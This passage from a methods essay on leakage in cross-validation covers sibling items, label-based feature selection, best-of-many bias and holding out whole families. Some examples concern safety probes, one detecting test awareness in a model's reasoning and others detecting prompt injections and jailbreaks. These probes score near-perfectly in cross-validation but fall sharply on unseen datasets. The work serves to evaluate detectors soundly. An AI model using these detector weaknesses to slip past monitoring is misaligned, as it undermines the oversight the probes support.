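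Other related items can be hard for a model to match. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted people's age, attention problems and reasoning scores from brain scans. In a dataset of 563 pairs of twins, allowing twins to be split between the training and test sets raised the correlation between predicted and actual age by only 0.04. Twins are the same age, so a model that matched a person to their twin would have had the correct age. The small increase suggests that the model rarely made that match.

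Duplicating participants had a much larger effect. Rosenblatt and colleagues duplicated the data of 20% of the participants in another dataset, which raised the correlation by 0.04 for age (from 0.80), 0.14 for reasoning (from 0.30) and 0.28 for attention problems (from 0.01). The formula applies to accuracy, not correlation, but it predicts the same pattern, with the largest inflation where the model performs worst without duplicates.

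Even heavy contamination can barely inflate a test score if the task is easy. *PRISM* (2026) re-examines a probe that Abdelnabi and Salem published in 2025 to detect whether a language model's reasoning shows awareness of a test. Each prompt came in a real and a hypothetical version, and 676 of the 1,370 test examples had their partner in training. A simple classifier that counted words scored 96.5% on this split and 96.0% after duplicates and split pairs were removed. It made so few errors without the leaked partners that they could add little to its score. Its strongest clues were words such as "test" and "hypothetical", an apparent shortcut that remained after the leakage was removed.

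### Siblings with opposite labels

Many careful benchmarks contain matched pairs with opposite labels, such as a safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart in XSTest. In leave-one-out, recognising the partner then leads to the wrong answer. If every item's only sibling is its partner, the expected score is

$$(1-m)\,a.$$

With $a=0.65$ and $m=0.5$, the score is 32.5%, so leave-one-out makes a mediocre detector look much worse than guessing.

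This happens because leave-one-out breaks up one pair at a time. Every other pair is complete, so the topic its members share appears once with each label and doesn't help predict the label. The held-out item's topic appears in the training data only in its partner, which has the opposite label. A flexible classifier can learn to associate the topic with that label and misclassify the held-out item. A classifier that relies on the real difference between the members of each pair is less likely to make this mistake.

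*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) reports such a case for a probe that detects conflicts between a supplied passage and what a language model has memorised. The dataset contains a conflicting and a non-conflicting version of each example. At one layer of the language model, the probe was 24.4% accurate when a random split separated some pairs, and 56% accurate when all pairs stayed together. By the formula, partners made more than half of the otherwise correct answers wrong. Leave-one-out would separate every pair, so its score could be lower still.

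A benchmark can contain both same-label and opposite-label siblings, and their effects on the score may cancel. Suppose each item has siblings of only one kind and the classifier recognises both kinds equally often. If its accuracy on new families is 65%, the effects cancel when 65 items have same-label siblings for every 35 that have opposite-label ones. The overall score would then match its accuracy on new families, even though the score would be too high for items with same-label siblings and too low for the others.

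Holding out both members of a pair together keeps a classifier from being misled by a test item's partner in the training data. In *Machine Learning Classification to Identify the Stage of Brain-Computer Interface Therapy*, Mohanty, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used brain scans taken from 20 stroke patients before and after therapy, and held out both of a patient's scans in each round to avoid what they called "twinning" bias.

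But a score below chance can have other causes. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, describe a constructed experiment with four runs, each containing one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement is always 10 in the first trial and 20 in the second, whatever the condition. When a run with A first is held out, B comes first in two of the three training runs, so A has the higher training average. The classifier learns that high values mean A and gets both held-out trials wrong. When a run with B first is held out, it learns the opposite and is wrong again. The accuracy is therefore 0%, even though no run is in both the training and test sets.

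### Shulman's model of recordings

In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) works out when a classifier can use siblings instead of the intended property. The paper is about systems that identify drones from their radio signals. Researchers typically make a few continuous recordings and cut each into many short segments, so each recording is a family and its segments are siblings with the same label.

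In the model, each segment is a list of 20 numbers,

$$x=\mu_y+\nu_r+\varepsilon.$$

The class average $\mu_y$ depends on the type of drone and affects only the first number. The signature $\nu_r$ represents things like background interference. It depends on the recording, is unrelated to the type of drone, and affects the other 19 numbers. The last term is random noise that differs for every segment.

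For a new recording, only the first number is informative. The best achievable accuracy is

$$\mathrm{ACC}^*=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the two class averages, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Shulman chose $\Delta$ to make this about 0.65.

For a new segment of a known recording, the signature can give the answer away. If the signatures are strong, segments from the same recording lie close together. A boundary that puts the training recordings on the correct sides will then also classify their held-out segments correctly. Cover's theorem gives the chance that a flat boundary through the origin can do this for $N$ recordings with $p$ signature features:

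$$C(N,p)=2^{1-N}\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Here $p=19$. With two classes of $R$ recordings each, $N=2R$, and separation is certain for up to 9 recordings per class. The formula gives a chance of separation of 86% for 16 recordings per class, 50% for 19 and less than 0.1% for 32, whereas Shulman describes the chance as collapsing soon after 9.

Shulman tested the model with simulated datasets of 8 recordings per class and 50 segments per recording. The table gives the balanced accuracy of a random forest, averaged over ten datasets, as the signatures become stronger. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the per-class accuracies. The last column gives the value of $m$ that the inflation formula implies, with $d=1$ because every segment has siblings.

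| Strength of signature | Segments split at random | Whole recordings held out | Implied $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.628 | 0.617 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.735 | 0.600 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.903 | 0.566 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.515 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.492 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the training set contains many segments related to the test segment, but nothing identifies them as related, so the two scores are almost equal. At strength 2, the forest scores almost perfectly on random segments but does little better than guessing on new recordings.

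Shulman equates a gap of about 0.5 with $1-\mathrm{ACC}^*$, but the best achievable accuracy here is 0.65, which would give a gap of only 0.35. The actual gap at strength 2 is larger, at 0.48, because the trained forest doesn't reach the best achievable accuracy. It has only 16 recordings to learn from, so the signatures outweigh the one useful feature, and accuracy on new recordings falls to 0.515. The $a$ in the inflation formula is therefore the accuracy the trained classifier achieves on new families, which can be much lower than the best possible.

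Adding more recordings helped surprisingly little. At the same strength, going from 2 to 32 recordings per class lowered the score on random segments from 0.999 to 0.972, while accuracy on new recordings stayed between 0.50 and 0.61. A flat boundary could almost never separate 64 recordings by class, but a random forest can draw more complicated boundaries.

### Real drone recordings

Shulman found a smaller but still serious gap in DroneRF, a public dataset of drone signals. Two receivers recorded different halves of the radio band at once, so Shulman treated each simultaneous pair of files as one recording. This left four recordings each of two drone models, AR and Bebop. Macro-F1, the average of the two drones' F1 scores, was 0.74 when segments were split at random and 0.46 when whole recordings were held out. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

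By Cover's theorem, a flat boundary can always separate eight recordings described by 19 signature features. The score on random segments is only 0.74, which suggests that real signatures are harder to recognise than the strong ones in the simulation. If we treat macro-F1 as a rough stand-in for accuracy, the implied $m$ is about 0.5.

The lower score, 0.46, is also uncertain. Shulman gives an interval of 0.439 to 0.470, but calculated it by resampling individual predictions, as if segments of the same recording were independent. A separate comparison that also kept whole recordings together gave a score of 0.524. The 0.46 may also be slightly too low because of the label-balance effect that Austin and colleagues describe. Holding out one AR recording leaves three for training against four of Bebop, which pushes the classifier towards the wrong answer. Both lower scores are still close to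 chance, so 0.74 is not a fair estimate for new recordings.

The dataset also has only one recording without a drone. When Shulman held out whole drone recordings, the AUC for detecting whether any drone was present fell only from 0.985 to 0.978. Segments of the background recording were still in both the training and test sets, so the 0.978 is not evidence that the detector would work against a new background.

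### Hop trials after knee surgery

Karbalaie, Abtahi and Häger (2026) measured the effect in people in *Participant-Aware Model Validation for Repeated-Measures Data*. They recorded 623 sideways hops by 72 people who had had knee ligament surgery, with 5 to 10 hops per person. The task was to predict from a person's movements whether they feared another injury. Each person's label came from one questionnaire answer, so all their hops shared it.

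For six of the ten classifiers, the table compares ten-fold cross-validation on single hops with a test that held out all of one person's hops at a time. The last column again gives the implied $m$, with $d=1$.

| Classifier | Single hops | Whole people held out | Implied $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra trees | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
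| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Extra trees, a relative of the random forest, beat logistic regression by 21 points on single hops but by only 2 points on new people. The 2-point lead means little because accuracy varied widely from person to person, giving a standard error of about 4 points. A team that relied on the single-hop scores would have chosen the more complex classifier mainly for its ability to recognise people. Karbalaie and colleagues also picked their ten features using all the hops, so even the lower scores may be too high, a problem covered in the next section.

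The two linear classifiers gained least from siblings, but this result may not carry over to linear probes. The classifiers had only ten features to tell 72 people apart, whereas a probe may have several thousand features for 20 templates. By Cover's theorem, a flat boundary can then always separate the templates by label, as long as their activations have no special alignment. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a boundary.

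A gap between two such scores doesn't by itself prove that the higher one is wrong. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) describes a dispute over medical classifiers. Saeb and colleagues argued that random splits of records greatly underestimate error because classifiers identify people instead of disease. Little and colleagues replied that holding out whole people might overestimate error. The paper proposes permutation tests to detect whether a classifier is identifying people.

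One way to run such a test is to shuffle the labels between people while giving all of each person's records the same label. The labels then contain no information about disease, so a score well above chance must come from recognising people. In the invented benchmark, shuffling labels between families would reduce $a$ to 0.5. With the same $d$ and $m$, the expected leave-one-out score would be $0.5+0.72\times0.5$, or 86%, even though the labels would contain no information about harm.

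The high scores in the drone and hop studies came from k-fold cross-validation, and neither study ran leave-one-out on single segments or hops. Leave-one-out would have kept every sibling of the test item in training, so the inflation would probably have been at least as large. In the hop study it could have grown only a little, because when one of a person's nine hops was tested, ten-fold cross-validation already kept about seven of the other eight in training. In a benchmark of same-label pairs, switching from five-fold to leave-one-out would raise the inflation by about a quarter if $a$ and $m$ stayed the same.

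## How data preparation and model choice raise the score

A leave-one-out score can be too high even when no two items are related. Developers often prepare the whole dataset before they start the loop, so information derived from the scored item may be in the training set even though the item itself is left out. They may also run the loop for many versions of a classifier and report only the best score. Both practices cause leakage, meaning that information used in training or model choice makes the test score higher than the classifier's performance on new cases of the intended kind.

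### Random labels and thousands of genes

The classic demonstration comes from cancer research around 2000, when laboratories began measuring thousands of genes in a few dozen tissue samples. Several groups reported classifiers that used only two or three genes and made almost no errors. In *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, Ambroise and McLachlan (2002) tested how much of this accuracy came from how the groups had chosen the genes.

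Ambroise and McLachlan took 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue, with measurements of 2,000 genes. They shuffled the labels at random, so that no gene carried any real information about them. They then trained a support vector machine on all the genes and repeatedly dropped the least useful ones. This selection used all 62 samples, and only the later training took place inside the leave-one-out loop. Over 20 shuffles, the average leave-one-out error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with eight. When they repeated the selection in every round of ten-fold cross-validation, the error was 40% to 45%, about what uninformed guessing would give with this mix of labels.

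The bias was smaller with the true labels, because some genes do differ between tumours and normal tissue. Another method, using three genes, had a leave-one-out error of 6.5% on the colon data and zero on a set of leukaemia samples. The corrected estimates were about 15% for the colon data and about 5% for the leukaemia samples.

*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) reports a similar simulation. Each dataset had 20 samples with 6,000 random values, and the researchers arbitrarily assigned ten samples to each class.

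| Steps repeated without the scored sample | Result |
|---|---|
| None | No errors in 98.2% of datasets |
| Training, but not gene selection | No errors in 90.2% of datasets |
| Gene selection and training | Median of 11 errors out of 20 |

Leaving a sample out of training hardly helped if the selection had already used it. The median of 11 errors, compared with the 10 expected from guessing, may reflect the label-balance effect described earlier, since the classes were equal in size. Simon also cites a breast cancer study that computed its error rate both ways. Among patients who stayed free of disease, the classifier was wrong for 12 of 44 with the faulty method and 18 of 44 with the correct one. The second figure appeared only in the online supplement.

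### Why label-based selection does so much harm

Suppose a team has 50 prompts, half of them harmful, and 5,000 features that are pure noise. By chance, some features will have a higher average among the harmful prompts and some a lower one. If the team keeps the 20 features with the largest differences, the two groups' averages on those features will differ by about 0.9 standard deviations.

The team calculated those differences from all 50 prompts, so a typical harmful prompt lies about 0.45 standard deviations towards the harmful side on each chosen feature. That is still true when the prompt is the one held out. A lean of this size on one feature is weak evidence, but over $k$ independent features the leans add up in proportion to $k$, while the noise grows only with $\sqrt{k}$. If $\delta$ is the difference between the averages, a classifier that assigns each prompt to the group with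 the nearer average is right with a probability of roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{k}\,\delta}{2}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{20}\times 0.9}{2}\right)\approx 0.98.$$

Retraining without the held-out prompt lowers this slightly, to about 97%. On new prompts the same classifier would be right half the time.

Selection inflates the score this much because it uses the held-out item's label and searches a pool big enough to contain large chance differences. Probes often have enough features for such differences to occur. Label-based selection on the full dataset may also explain the perfect leave-one-out score from 14 urine samples described earlier.

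### Other preparation steps

Target encoding also uses labels. It replaces a category, such as a prompt's author, with the share of positives in that category. If an author wrote only two prompts and the team calculates the share before holding out a prompt, that prompt's label determines half of its own feature value. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, tested this with random categories unrelated to the label. Encoding them on the full dataset raised a logistic regression's AUC by 0.059 when each category had about two items, and by 0.006 when each had about fifty.

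Developers can balance a dataset by oversampling the rarer class. They either copy its items or use a method called SMOTE to create new items between existing ones. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a customer-retention benchmark, cites work by Vandewiele and colleagues on pregnancy data, where applying SMOTE before the split put near neighbours in both the training and test sets. In leave-one-out evaluation, a nearest-neighbour classifier could label every copied item correctly by matching it to a remaining copy, even if the features were noise. But oversampling directly raises the score only for the rarer class, and only with classifiers that can memorise items. A search for duplicates will also often expose the problem. Label-based selection can raise the score for both classes, even with a simple linear classifier, and it creates no duplicates.

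Scaling features and filling in missing values usually do the least harm, because they don't use labels. If a team fills gaps with the average of 50 prompts, the held-out prompt contributes only 2% of that average. But *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, cites a proof by Moscovich and Rosset that even preparation that doesn't use labels can bias cross-validation. Sharma adds that this bias can make the score too high or too low.

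### Recent measurements

Two studies from 2026 compared these steps on tabular data. Sharma used eight datasets and three types of classifier, and Roth, in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used 2,047 datasets. The table shows how much AUC changed when a step used the full dataset instead of only the training items.

| Step | Sharma | Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Target encoding | +0.024 | +0.021 |
| Label-based feature selection | +0.019 | +0.001 with few features, +0.018 with many |
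| Oversampling | not tested | +0.069 with 2,000 items, +0.247 with 50 |
| Filling in missing values | −0.001 | not tested |
| Scaling | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Roth found that scaling added only about 0.005 to the score, even with 50 items. When Roth combined scaling, encoding without labels and a method for compressing features, the full-dataset version scored 0.007 lower than the correct one.

Feature selection looks much less harmful here than in the gene studies, largely because of the datasets. Roth's datasets had a median of 18 features and about 1,900 items, which leaves little room for chance differences. When the number of features approached the number of items, the score rose by as much as 0.10 on some datasets. Sharma added at least 150 noise features to each dataset. The gain was negligible on breast cancer data with 569 items, but about 0.05 on the Iris flower data, which has 150 items,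 and on a synthetic dataset with 250. It averaged about 0.025 for logistic regression and 0.007 for random forests. These averages are a poor guide to the gain for a probe with 5,000 features and 50 prompts.

The oversampling figures are less certain because Roth writes in one passage that the copies were added before the split and in another that they were confined to the training data. Only the first would be leakage. Neither study used leave-one-out, so the size of the effects may differ under that method.

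### A correct leave-one-out loop

The solution is to treat preparation as part of training and repeat all of it in every round.

```
function train(items, labels, setting):
    fill  = learn replacements for missing values from items
    scale = learn averages and spreads from the filled items
    keep  = choose features using these items and labels
    add oversampled copies of these items, if needed
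    model = fit the classifier and its threshold
    return a rule that applies fill, scale, keep and model

for i = 1 to n:
    rule = train(all items except i, their labels, setting)
    prediction[i] = rule(item i)

score = share of predictions that match the labels
final = train(all items, all labels, setting)
```

The rounds will often choose different features. This isn't a fault, because the score describes the whole procedure and not one list of features.

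Some steps can safely come before the leave-one-out loop. Baygin and colleagues give the example of converting units by a fixed formula, which learns nothing from the data. Extracting activations from a language model is also safe if the model wasn't trained on the benchmark. Compressing those activations with a method fitted to the benchmark belongs inside the loop, as do the threshold and any class weights estimated from the data. Baygin and colleagues warn that a step run with default software settings isn't fixed if it still learns from the items.

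### Choosing the best of many scores

Model choice can also inflate the leave-one-out score, even when every round is run correctly. A team building a probe has to choose a layer, a token position, a set of features, a regularisation strength and perhaps a threshold. It can reasonably run leave-one-out for each configuration and pick the one with the highest score, but it is a mistake to report that score as the probe's accuracy.

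Take 50 balanced prompts and features with no signal, so that every configuration has a true accuracy of 50%. If the outcomes are independent, the standard error of one score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{50}}\approx 0.071,$$

or about 7 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best of 20 configurations will score about 63%. A team that saw only this figure might conclude that the probe had learned something.

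Real configurations are rarely independent. Probes on neighbouring layers use similar activations and tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of scores has a correlation of $r$, the expected gain shrinks to $\sqrt{1-r}$ times its value for independent scores. The table shows the average best score when there is no signal.

| Number of configurations | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
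|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58% | 56% | 53% |
| 20 | 63% | 59% | 54% |
| 100 | 68% | 63% | 56% |

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect in simulations with 40 samples and 6,000 random genes. They chose the three best genes again in every leave-one-out round, so feature selection caused no leakage. They then tried a grid of values for two settings of a support vector machine and kept the pair with the lowest leave-one-out error. That error averaged 41.7%, but the chosen classifiers were wrong on 50% of new samples.

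Searching across different types of classifier has a similar effect. Boulesteix reported on a 2009 study with Strobl that applied many standard methods to real gene data with no link between genes and labels. The median error of the best method was 31% on colon data and 41% on prostate data. If the colon samples were the same ones that Ambroise and McLachlan used, calling every sample a tumour would give an error of only 35%, so the 31% is less striking than it looks.

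In Roth's study, choosing the best of ten configurations by test performance raised AUC by an average of 0.040 over a configuration picked at random, and by 0.115 with only 50 items. This gain is only partly inflation, because the chosen configuration may really be better. With 10,000 items the gain was still 0.039, but Roth estimates that about 90% of it came from real differences between the configurations. At about 2,000 items, chance accounted for most of the gain.

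Choosing the best of several random seeds can also raise the score. Roth found that the best of 100 seeds raised a random forest's AUC by 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing because it gave the same result with every seed.

The search can also lead developers to choose a worse configuration. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows that developers can overfit a high-variance selection score when they choose a model, just as a learning algorithm can overfit its training items. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias in a selection score. The variability of leave-one-out on a small benchmark is therefore a problem for choosing a configuration as well as for reporting its accuracy.

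### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation treats the choice of configuration as another part of training. An inner loop chooses and an outer loop scores. In the pseudocode above, the outer loop would call this function instead of `train`:

```
function choose_and_train(items, labels):
    for each setting:
        run the leave-one-out loop on these items only
    best = the setting with the highest score
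    return train(items, labels, best)
```

With 50 prompts, the outer loop holds one out. The inner loop runs leave-one-out on the other 49 for every configuration, and the best-scoring configuration is then trained on all 49 and classifies the held-out prompt. That prompt therefore does not influence the features, settings or weights used to classify it.

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Honest leave-one-out cross-validation for estimating post-tuning generalization error*, propose this design with leave-one-out in both loops. Let $f^{\lambda}_{-i,-j}$ be the classifier trained with setting $\lambda$ on all items except $i$ and $j$. The inner loop chooses

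$$\hat\lambda_i=\arg\min_{\lambda}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\,[f^{\lambda}_{-i,-j}(x_j)\neq y_j],$$

and the outer loop gives the honest estimate

$$\hat R_{\text{honest}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[f^{\hat\lambda_i}_{-i}(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

The setting can be chosen again for each held-out item, without using that item. If the items are independent, the resulting error estimate is unbiased for the error of the whole procedure, including the choice of setting, when the procedure is run on $n-1$ items. The argument is the same as the earlier one for ordinary leave-one-out.

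Wang and Zou tested it on support vector machines with ten possible regularisation strengths. They used simulated data and covtype, a public dataset large enough to measure the true error accurately. The table gives averages over 500 repetitions, in percent. The last two columns show the root mean squared error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth.

| Data and number of items | True error | Honest estimate | Winner's own score | Typical miss, honest | Typical miss, winner's score |
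|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 100 | 27.06 | 27.11 | 24.37 | 6.13 | 5.95 |
| Simulated, 300 | 23.47 | 23.36 | 22.19 | 3.00 | 2.92 |
| covtype, 100 | 30.38 | 30.34 | 26.73 | 6.95 | 6.48 |
| covtype, 300 | 25.95 | 25.77 | 24.38 | 3.14 | 3.18 |

The nested estimate removed almost all the bias but wasn't more accurate on a typical dataset. The winning configuration's own score was 2.7 points too high in the first row, but it varied less, which made up for the bias. Nesting is still useful because its errors don't systematically favour the classifier with the most settings to try. This matters when a team compares a heavily tuned probe with a simple baseline, or when a reader compares many published scores. Testing more than these ten configurations would increase the bias in the winner's score.

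On random data, where the true error was 50%, Varma and Simon's nested estimate for another type of classifier averaged 54.2%. They attribute the excess to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but an extra sample can't reduce the error when the data contain no signal. The label-balance effect is a more likely cause, because their outer loop removed one sample at a time from two classes of 20.

### Does nesting waste scarce data?

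Nested leave-one-out adds a second layer of testing without permanently setting any prompts aside, which matters because developers with small benchmarks sometimes object that they can't spare the items. With 50 prompts, a fixed three-way split might leave only 30 for training. In nested leave-one-out, the inner classifiers train on 48 and the outer ones on 49. After the outer loop has produced its score, the team runs the inner selection once more on all 50 prompts and trains the winner on all 50 for release.

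The real cost is computing time. With 20 configurations, nested leave-one-out on 50 prompts requires

$$50\times(49\times20+1)=49{,}050$$

rounds of training. That is manageable for small linear probes but not for large networks. An inner loop with ten folds would reduce the number to 10,050. For support vector machines and similar methods, Wang and Zou use a shortcut that makes the cost grow with the fourth power of the number of items instead of the fifth. Baygin and colleagues point out that nesting adds little if the team fixes every choice in advance and has a large enough untouched test set.

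Nesting covers only the choices made inside the loop. If the team looks at the outer score, adds new layers to the list and runs everything again, the outer score becomes a selection score too. The same is true if the team chose its features on the full dataset before the outer loop began.

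## Holding out whole families

If siblings in the training set raise an item's score, the obvious remedy is to remove them along with the item. In leave-one-family-out cross-validation each test set is a whole family, and the classifier trains on all the others. With families $F_1,\dots,F_G$ containing $n$ items in total, and $f_{-g}$ for the classifier trained without family $g$, the accuracy estimate is

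$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\text{items}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\sum_{i\in F_g}\mathbf{1}\,[f_{-g}(x_i)=y_i].$$

This formula counts every item equally, so large families have the most influence. Baygin and colleagues also give a version that counts every family equally, where $n_g$ is the number of items in family $g$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{\text{families}}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in F_g}\mathbf{1}\,[f_{-g}(x_i)=y_i].$$

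The invented benchmark has 20 templates of eight prompts each and 40 one-off prompts. Suppose a detector is right on 65% of prompts from new templates and 80% of new one-off prompts. It scores 68% if every prompt counts equally and 75% if every family does. Both figures are correct, but they describe different mixes of future prompts, so researchers should state which one they are reporting.

When every family contains a single item, both formulas reduce to ordinary leave-one-out. With hundreds of families, a developer can save time by holding out several whole families in each round. The method requires retraining, so it can't test a released detector whose training data are secret.

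### Choosing the family

The right family depends on what will be unfamiliar when the classifier is in use.

| What will be new | What to hold out together |
|---|---|
| A person | Every recording, scan or message from that person |
| A template | Every filling of it, including paraphrases and translations |
| An author | Everything the author wrote, across all templates |
| A generator, such as a language model that writes prompts | All of its outputs |
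| A source of data | The whole dataset, and any other dataset made from it |

Baygin and colleagues discuss scans of patients' eyes. A patient's two eyes have similar anatomy, so a test of accuracy on new patients has to hold out the scans of both. But if a clinic will use the classifier on a patient's second eye after labelling the first, the first eye's scans can stay in the training set.

Families can be nested. For example, a hospital has many patients, and each patient has many scans. The developer should hold out whole families at the level the claim is about. Families can also overlap. If one member of the team wrote five of the invented benchmark's templates, holding out one template at a time tests the detector on new templates by an author whose other templates are in the training data. To test a claim about new authors, the developer would have to hold out all five at once.

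Translations are easy to overlook when grouping related examples. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes probes trained on short scenarios in eight types of setting, with one type held out in each round. The scenarios exist in Chinese and English, and the study ran the two languages separately so that a translation of a held-out scenario couldn't appear in training.

Holding out a family changes the score but doesn't make the classifier generalise better. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) gives the example of probes that grade essays by language learners. Exams often set the topic, so within one collection the topic can predict a writer's level. Holding out a whole collection lowers the score of a probe that relied on topics, but the probe can still learn to rely on them from the other collections.

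### Origins in domain generalisation

The method comes from domain generalisation, a field in which researchers train models on data from several settings, or domains, and test them on an unseen one. A typical task is to recognise objects in sketches after training on photographs, paintings and cartoons. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes leave-one-domain-out cross-validation as a way to choose a model's hyperparameters. The paper points out that this method assumes the training and test domains are drawn from one larger population of domains.

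The leave-one-out theorem also applies to whole families if the $G$ families are independent draws from a population of families. The average score across held-out families, with each family weighted equally, is then an unbiased estimate of how accurately a classifier trained on $G-1$ families would perform on a new one. But researchers rarely draw families at random, and usually take the public datasets they can find.

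Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to improve performance on new domains. They trained 45,900 networks and found that careful ordinary training matched the best published results. On one collection of images, it averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method, although they also used a larger network than most earlier work. Accuracy varied much more between test domains, from 78.0% to 97.8%.

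### Fomin's 18 datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the method to probes that detect malicious prompts. The 18 public datasets contained about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included harmful requests, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password, and jailbreaks, which are written to bypass a model's safety rules. The benign prompts included office emails and everyday instructions. Two of the datasets used the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them, leaving 17 to hold out one at a time.

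The main probe was a logistic regression on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation, 0.997 on separate test items from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each dataset was held out. This means it misranked 0.4% of pairs of one positive and one negative example in cross-validation, and 8.8% with datasets held out. The gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets was similar or larger for the other three language models.

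| Language model | Five-fold AUC | AUC with datasets held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Six datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each dataset when it was included in training and when it was held out. These figures are for Llama.

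| Dataset | Accuracy when familiar | Accuracy when held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, and Deepset's test set has only 116 items, so sampling differences could account for the two smallest gaps. The other gaps are too large to explain that way.

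Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so the source of a prompt in those datasets determines its label. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because on five datasets with a reasonable mix of labels, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the probe had not been trained on the dataset being tested.

Results also varied widely around the average. Llama's probe detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that dataset was held out, but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. On InjecAgent, where instructions are hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe detected none. The cross-validation scores were all above 0.99, so a developer could not have predicted these differences from them.

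*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test on Llama with 29 datasets, 168,440 prompts and five probe designs. AUC fell from 0.998 in cross-validation to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design. Fomin worked on both studies, which share many datasets, so the second is a useful extension but not independent confirmation.

### Signs of the source dataset

The gap suggests that the probes relied on cues specific to their training datasets. To test whether such cues were available, Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, with the aim that each number represents a single concept. The classifier was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. A version that used the raw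 activations was right 89.1% of the time.

By comparison, Torralba and Efros's classifier named the source of a photo 39% of the time. But some of the prompt datasets are easy to tell apart because their contents are so different, such as office emails and attempts to extract a password. The 96.6% result shows that a probe could recognise the source, but not that the malicious-prompt probe did so.

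Fomin therefore measured how much each feature's weight depended on particular datasets. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on everything, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without dataset $i$, the coefficient retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A feature whose weight falls from 4 to 1 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.25. Fomin classed features with a retention of 0.5 or less as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off, since 0.3 would give 7 shortcuts on Llama and 0.7 would give 28. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama looked like good features by a simpler check, because they were active much more often on malicious prompts than on benign ones.

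A feature can have low retention without being a shortcut. Almost all the password-extraction attacks are in Mosscap, so a feature that detects such attacks would lose much of its weight without that dataset. But every Mosscap prompt also comes with the same system prompt about guarding a password. A feature that only recognised this text would lose its weight too, so retention can't distinguish between the two.

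Removing the 14 features lowered the mean AUC on held-out datasets with both labels only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Verma found that deleting a thousand telling words from the fake-news corpus also had little effect. Fomin explicitly does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

### Seven changes to training

Fomin also tried seven ways to make the probes less dependent on the source dataset. The table gives the change in the overall held-out result, apparently in accuracy.

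| Change to training | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| Penalise a network if a second classifier can name the dataset from its features | +0.4 |
| Delete the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weight prompts by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
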